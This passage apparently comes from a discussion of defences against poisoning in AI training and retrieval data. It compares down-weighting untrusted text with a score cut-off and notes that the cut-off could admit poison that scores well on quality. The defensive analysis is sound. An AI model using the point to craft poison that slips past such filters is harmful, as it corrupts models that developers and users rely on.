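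The result doesn't apply directly to training, because a training document with a low weight still has some effect on the model, whereas an entry ranked 16th has no effect on the answer. A developer who lowers the weight of untrusted text would probably lose less of it. But a cut-off on a score that combines quality and trust would work much like the ranking. It could exclude every honest document from an untrusted source while still admitting poison that scores well enough on quality.
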